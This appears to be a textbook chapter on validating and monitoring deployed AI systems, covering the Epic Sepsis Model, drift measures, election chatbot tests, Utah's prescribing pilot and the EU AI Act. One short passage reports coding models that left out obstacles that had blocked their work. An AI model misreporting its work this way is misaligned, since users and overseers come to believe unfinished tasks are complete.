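External validation tests a finished model on data from places or times not covered by the data used to build it. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic, a large American electronic health records company. The model regularly scores hospital patients for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, so that staff can treat it early. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model when there was little independent evidence about it.

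Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in 2021. Its AUROC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. The published figures imply these results at the alert threshold the hospital used:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added little to what staff already knew. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics.

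The timing of the model's scores was another problem. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so a high score could mean that staff already suspected an infection. Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined this in 2024 using 77,582 hospital stays at the same university. The AUROC was 0.62 for scores calculated before a patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, no better than guessing, when they also excluded scores calculated after treatment began. A validation that includes every score can therefore credit a model with warnings that came too late to help.

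Epic disputed the first study's conclusions and in 2022 announced a revised model with a more standard definition of sepsis and less reliance on antibiotic orders. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. That should help with local differences, but each hospital may then have a different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at others.

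### Monitoring a model in use

A model that passes external validation can still fail later. Wong and colleagues counted the sepsis model's alerts at 24 American hospitals as the first wave of COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before, but the number of alerts increased by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan turned the alerts off that April.

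Drift detection looks for changes like this by comparing recent inputs or scores with those from an earlier period. It doesn't need true outcomes, so it can work within days. A common measure in lending is the population stability index:

PSI = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a major change. When patients are divided into those with and without an alert, the jump from 9% to 21% gives a PSI of 0.12. That counts as a moderate change, although alerts per patient more than doubled. A hospital would do better to set its own limit, based on how many alerts its staff can handle.

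Like adversarial validation, drift detectors can raise alarms about harmless changes and miss concept shift.

Overall figures can hide drift in a small group. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases a month and flags 10% of them, and the rate then doubles to 20% in a group that makes up 2% of cases. The overall rate rises only to 10.2%, which is within ordinary monthly variation. The change would be obvious among the group's own 200 cases. But checking many groups produces false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, an operator should expect two or three a month.

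#### Late and altered outcomes

The operator needs true outcomes to check whether the predictions are still right, and these can arrive late. A lender may wait two years to learn who defaulted, and by then it may have approved thousands of loans with a faulty model. Early signs such as a missed first payment can help if they predict default equally well in every group. The operator can also estimate accuracy from the model's own scores, but only while the scores remain calibrated, and calibration is part of what the operator is trying to check.

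When an alert leads to treatment that prevents an illness, the alert can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records then show 30 seriously ill patients, so the share of correct alerts seems to be 30% instead of 60%. If treatment works better in one group, the model will look less precise for that group. Running a new version without showing staff its alerts avoids this effect, but only during a trial period and only if staff aren't already acting on another version's alerts.

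#### Missing group data

Many organizations don't record race or disability, sometimes because the law restricts it, so they can't calculate error rates for each group. American lenders and regulators sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates tend to make gaps in error rates look smaller. For example, if two groups are equal in size, the method assigns 20% of each group to the other, and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. If the mistakes are related to the model's errors, for example because both are more common in certain neighborhoods, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

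Asking a sample of users to report their group voluntarily gives better information, but those who answer may differ from those who don't. An organization can also pay for a separate audit with volunteers who agree to share these details. This protects everyone else's privacy, but the results come from volunteers under test conditions and may not hold for the organization's own customers.

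## The case for assessing the deployed system as a whole

Many researchers argue that safety and fairness belong to a deployed system and not to the model inside it. The argument has two premises:

1. Whether a system is safe or fair depends on what happens to the people it affects.
2. What happens to them depends on the threshold, the users and the setting as well as on the model.

Two systems built on the same model can differ in safety and fairness, so a score for the model alone can't establish that a system is safe or fair.

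Face recognition in shops illustrates the second premise. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used it from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Because of false matches, staff confronted innocent customers and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* attributes the harm partly to poor photographs, poor staff training and the decision to use the software mainly in non-white neighborhoods. The choice of locations alone can put some groups at greater risk. Suppose the software wrongly flags one visit in 1,000 for every group of customers, and a chain installs it in 80% of its stores in one district and 20% in another. Innocent customers in the first district are then four times as likely to be flagged, even though tests of the model would show equal error rates.

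Few people would reject either premise. The disagreement is about how much outcomes vary between settings. If they varied little, a model score would be a good enough guide in practice. The conclusion is also easy to overstate, because a bad model score can still be a strong reason not to use the model, even though a good one can't show that a system is safe.

### Three versions of the argument

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) make the strongest claim in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, that fairness is a property of a whole institution, such as a court, and not of a tool that the court uses. Programmers often treat software as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore everything around it. Selbst and colleagues therefore call this an "abstraction error" when the goal is fairness.

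Their main example is a tool that scores defendants' risk for a judge. Its developer might promise that the recommended thresholds keep the racial gap in treatment below some limit, but that promise doesn't apply if the judge uses a different threshold. Suppose the developer recommends detaining anyone who scores 7 or more out of 10, which covers 20% of both group A and group B, while 30% of group A and 45% of group B score 5 or more. A cautious judge who detains everyone scoring 5 or more would apply the same rule to all defendants and still produce a 15-point gap.

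Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, which means leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair. They describe four others:

- **Portability:** reusing a tool in a place with different needs, such as another court district.
- **Formalism:** treating fairness as nothing more than a formula. An employer who wrongly passes a resume loses an hour on an interview, but a court that wrongly rates someone as dangerous may keep that person in jail, so the same measure doesn't suit both.
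- **Ripple effect:** overlooking how a tool changes the people who use it. Risk scores in sentencing could lead judges to put more weight on preventing new crimes and less on rehabilitation, because the score measures only the risk of new crimes.
- **Solutionism:** assuming that the answer must involve technology at all.

Nobody can model a whole court system, and Selbst and colleagues accept that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They recommend drawing the boundary to include at least one technical element and one social element. For the risk tool, that could mean testing the score together with judges' responses to it, which is difficult but possible.

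In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar conclusion about misuse for a different reason. They argue that a model often lacks the information needed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which isn't in the model's input. A model that never helped with phishing would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defenses against misuse to be outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous sites.

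Their essay makes a more limited claim than its title. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and they think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that studying models makes sense for some problems, including wrong answers about elections. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Both sides would have developers train models to refuse some requests, so they disagree less than their titles suggest.

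Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turn the argument into a plan for testing. They divide evaluation into three layers, which testers can work on at the same time:

| Layer | What it examines | Example for misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The AI system and its technical parts | How often it produces false statements |
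| Human interaction | People using the system | Whether users believe them |
| Systemic impact | Society, the economy and the environment | Whether trust in news falls |

Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023 and found that most belonged to the capability layer. Coverage was narrow even within a single kind of harm. Of 83 evaluations of how systems portray social groups, 60 covered only text, and many "discriminatory bias" tests looked only at binary gender or skin color. Testing has grown a lot since then, so the count is out of date, but the layers still help show what a particular test leaves out.

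This is the most modest version of the argument and the best supported. It holds only that effects on users and society need their own measurements, which people can accept even if they think a model can be unfair in itself.

### Chatbots and voting rules

Two cases from late 2026 show how hard it can be to tell a model's faults from a system's. The first began with a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections, which Gardner (2026) reports for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave inaccurate or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT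 one in ten.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an NPR story, reports that the testers did part of their research through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The testers replied that they had checked API answers against web answers internally and found them comparable.

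If that comparison is right, the website's safeguards made little difference to these errors, which probably came from something both versions share. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's exception for election answers. But only a test of the product that voters use could show this. Testers would need about 500 independent answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 33% to 25%.

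The sources a chatbot reads are also part of the system, and they can introduce errors. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots. The chatbots were frequently wrong, often because they cited websites whose incorrect information seemed to have been written with AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that two of its models, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, had searched the web for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms, and took this as evidence that users consistently get up-to-date information. But search rates don't show whether the sources are accurate, so a developer also has to check which pages the chatbot relies on.

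All of these tests, even those that used the public product, belong to Weidinger and colleagues' capability layer, so they don't measure how many people were misled. Gardner reports that the chatbots gave no usable answer to 32% of the Spanish questions about voting and 14% of the same questions in English. How much that harms Spanish speakers depends on what they do next. A voter who goes to the official election website may be better off than one who receives a confident wrong answer. States United's *AI and Elections* comes closer to measuring this harm because it also checks whether ChatGPT and Google's AI reliably direct voters to their state's official site.

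Harm also depends on how often people ask chatbots how to vote. NPR's reporters got lists of candidates to consider from four of five chatbots, usually after two or three prompts, and OpenAI objected that this was not how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests for whom or what to vote for appear in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Even at that low rate, a service with 10 million daily conversations would receive 1,000 such requests a day. An assessment needs both NPR's test, which shows that the safeguard can fail, and usage figures, which show how often it matters.

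### A fault that instructions reduced

The second case concerns AI models that write software. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models were more likely than an earlier model to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't hear about the missing file may think the job is finished. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

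Codex gives the model added instructions, so its users are using a different system from companies that run the same model in their own software. Testing the model without those instructions would overstate the problem for Codex users, while testing Codex would understate it for companies that have not added similar instructions.

The case also supports testing models separately, since OpenAI had to know about the fault before it could write instructions to reduce it. A fix in the model itself would have reached every customer, not only Codex users.

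### What model tests do better

Model tests are cheap and fast. The midterm testers had collected 151,872 answers by late October, while the British trial of chatbots for medical advice collected 2,400 from its participants. The trial was also published about two years after the models it tested were released. Waiting for a user trial of every version would make releases impractically slow, and the results would be out of date by the time they appeared. But findings about people may last longer than findings about a model. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms whichever chatbot they use, so a new version may need only a small trial to check whether it asks better questions.

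Model tests also allow fair comparisons. If two hospitals use different products and one has better results, the cause could be its staff or patients. Testing both products on the same cases rules out those causes.

General-purpose models are also difficult to assess in deployment because they have no single setting. A company whose model helps with homework, tax forms and computer code can't run a trial for every use. But it can identify the most common and most dangerous uses from records of what people ask, and test those with real users. Businesses that build specific products on the model can then test those themselves.

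A business that deploys a model often lacks the access it needs to assess it. A hospital usually can't see a vendor's training data, and the vendor may change the model without notice. Comparing outputs with outcomes requires records, control of the threshold and enough cases, but not the training data or the model's internal workings. A clinic that sees 200 relevant patients a year can't measure a small gap between groups on its own. Several clinics could pool their results, or the vendor could collect them, as long as the clinics keep enough local detail to notice an unusual problem at one of them.

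Some faults also appear almost everywhere a model is used. For example, the Cognitec software's false matches of Black women would affect every police force that used it at a low threshold, and it would be wasteful for each force to discover this separately. A good result for the whole system can even hide such a fault. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 90% of its mistakes, so 1% of final decisions are wrong. If the reviewers' workload then doubles and they catch only 60%, the final error rate rises to 4%. Testing the model alone would have shown in advance how much the system depended on its reviewers.

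The last objection is that if everyone shares responsibility, nobody will take it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their view makes responsibility "extremely messy". Fast Company Middle East compares AI developers to food suppliers. If only restaurants have to meet a safety standard, suppliers may relax their own checks because they expect the restaurant to inspect everything. Some evidence suggests that duties already go unassigned when several companies are involved. Fortune (2024) reported that when an earlier group of testers found errors in chatbots' election answers, a Meta spokesperson told reporters that developers using its model should read a guide to responsible use, but wasn't sure whether the guide specifically covered elections.

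These objections are good reasons to keep testing models, but a model's score still isn't sufficient. A sensible approach is for whoever can change a part of the system to test that part. The developer would test for faults that are likely to appear in many settings and publish the results for each group. The organization that uses the model would test its own threshold, staff and procedures, and report faults to the developer.

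### Steps in a system assessment

A full assessment is worth the effort when mistakes can seriously hurt people. It has seven steps, and a bad result at one step often means returning to an earlier one.

**1. The organization defines the use and the population.** It writes down what decision the system will influence, whom it will affect, which errors matter most and what happens now without it. Bergman and colleagues describe a model that reads street signs in the United States, Indonesia, Japan and the UK. A test set of American signs can't show that the model works in the other three countries, and the UK follows a different standard for signs. The developer may also need images of old signs, rural roads and poor light. Defining the population as "drivers" would be too vague because it doesn't specify where the model has to work.

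The organization uses the methods in the previous section to test each component: the model, the threshold, the search tool, the data feed and the screen that staff will see. It should test the exact version and settings it plans to deploy. If it has to test through another interface, it should compare a sample of answers from that interface and the deployed one.

**3. Silent run on live cases.** The system processes real cases, but nobody sees its output. This can show that an input is often missing, that results arrive too late, or that staff would receive 60 alerts a day when they have time for 20. In Amsterdam, a silent run on current welfare applications could have shown before the pilot how many more investigations the system would cause, but not how investigators would respond.

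**4. User pilot.** A small number of staff use the system on real cases, with a safeguard against serious mistakes. If possible, the organization chooses at random who gets it. Randomizing by staff member usually works better than randomizing by case, because anything staff learn from the tool will also affect how they handle cases where it is switched off.

This reduces the amount of information in the data, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each person handles m cases and the correlation between their results is ρ, then

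effective number of cases = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 clinicians, 40 patients each and a within-clinician correlation of 0.05, 4,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,360 independent ones. Adding clinicians therefore helps more than adding patients for each clinician.

The pilot should also record which outputs staff reject and for whom. In face recognition, even careful staff may be unable to correct the software's errors, because it is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, as the Federation of American Scientists notes.

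A deployed system should usually be compared with what people do now, faults included, using cases from the same months. The system may do better on some measures and worse on others. Suppose staff currently make the wrong decision for 12% of group A and 18% of group B, and the new system lowers those rates to 8% and 16%. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 6 percentage points to 8. If the decision is a diagnosis, rejecting the system would mean more wrong diagnoses in both groups, so it probably makes sense to adopt it and work on the gap. If the two groups compete for a fixed number of jobs, the wider gap is a stronger objection, because one applicant's gain is another's loss.

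Before the pilot, the organization decides which results would end it and who has the authority to end it. An organization that can accept serious errors in 1% of cases could stop if it finds at least 6 in the first 200 cases. That would happen less than 2% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 80% of the time if it were 4%. Without a stopping rule, people tend to argue about what the results mean after they have an interest in the answer. British police, for example, raised their face-matching threshold and then lowered it again within weeks. That decision would have been easier to judge against targets for both false matches and lost leads that had been agreed beforehand.

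Someone has to check results after the launch and repeat the component tests whenever the model, the instructions or the user group changes. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aircraft, rail and car industries, considers only models that finish learning before they enter service. This makes certification simpler, because a model that keeps learning can soon differ from the one that passed the tests. A hospital can get some of the same protection from a contract that bars the vendor from changing the model without notice.

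These steps can't reveal every harm. A pilot in one office won't show what happens when every employer in a city uses the same system, which is why Weidinger and colleagues treat systemic impact as a separate layer.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that follows several of these steps. An AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes how oversight loosens as the number of patients grows:

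| Patients | What a physician does | Highest error rate consistent with no errors found |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterward | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample |

The last column isn't from Becker's. It uses the calculation from the previous section for a test that finds no errors, and it assumes that the physician notices every mistake.

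The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits how much harm a wrong choice can do, whatever the model's error rate. No model score would reflect this safeguard. The same model would need much stricter oversight if it could prescribe opioids.

The early stages would still provide little evidence about small groups. Suppose a tenth of patients have dark skin, on which the redness of acne can be harder to see. The first 100 patients would include about 10 of them, and finding no errors among 10 people is consistent with a true error rate of up to 26%. Even after 500 patients, with no errors among the 50 or so in that group, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The state could solve this by loosening oversight for each group only once enough of its members had received correct prescriptions.

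The weekly sample also has to be large enough. If 2% of prescriptions are wrong and the physician checks 20 a week, the physician has only a one-in-three chance of seeing a mistake in a given week. A physician who sees only the information a patient gave the AI also can't notice what the patient left out, such as a pregnancy that makes some acne treatments unsuitable. Follow-up calls to some patients would be a better check for such omissions.

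Becker's describes the stages by number of patients. A count alone is a weak reason to reduce oversight, because a system could reach its 500th patient with a poor record. The pilot would be safer if each stage also required an error rate below a published limit and a comparison with acne patients who saw a doctor.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a system assessment. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

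| Article | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life, including foreseeable misuse, and test against measures chosen in advance |
| 10 | Provider | Use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and that reflect the setting of use |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, state the accuracy in the instructions, and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning |
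| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend it if it seems to pose a serious risk |

Article 26 also makes deployers responsible for the relevance and representativeness of any input data they control. This division roughly assigns each duty to whoever can change the part concerned. However, the article doesn't explicitly require deployers to measure error rates for each group among their own cases, so a company could follow the instructions carefully and never discover that its error rates differ between groups.

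Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. Until the duties apply, a European city that repeated Amsterdam's experiment would have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

In the United States, the practice of assessing the deployed system as a whole is most developed for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a device for a stated use, so a manufacturer can't get approval for a model in general. With its Canadian and British counterparts, the FDA published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), ten nonbinding principles that call for data that represent the intended patients, tests under clinically relevant conditions, attention to how people and the model perform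 together, and monitoring after release. The FDA can also approve a plan for future updates in advance. If the plan states what the manufacturer may change and how it will test each change, the manufacturer doesn't need a new review for every version.

Some clinical software is exempt from this review. Under a 2016 law, a tool that gives doctors recommendations might not count as a medical device if the doctors can review the reasons for each recommendation themselves and don't have to rely mainly on it. The exemption relies on doctors to catch bad advice. The evidence from mammography and the Kenyan clinics suggests that whether they do depends on the tool, the staff and the support they receive, so a hospital should test exempt tools as carefully as approved ones.

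NIST, the agency behind the face recognition tests, also publishes the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) for AI of all kinds. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (describe the setting and who could be affected), measure, and manage. Mapping comes before measuring because an organization can't know which error rates to measure until it knows how a system will be used and whom it will affect.

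NIST also started a program in 2024, ARIA, to develop ways of testing AI with people. It combines model testing, red teaming (in which people try to make the system fail) and field testing, in which people use an application as they ordinarily would. The pilot used low-risk tasks, such as planning meals and trips. Methods that work on these tasks will need further trials before anyone relies on them in a court or a hospital, where users are under more pressure and mistakes do more harm.
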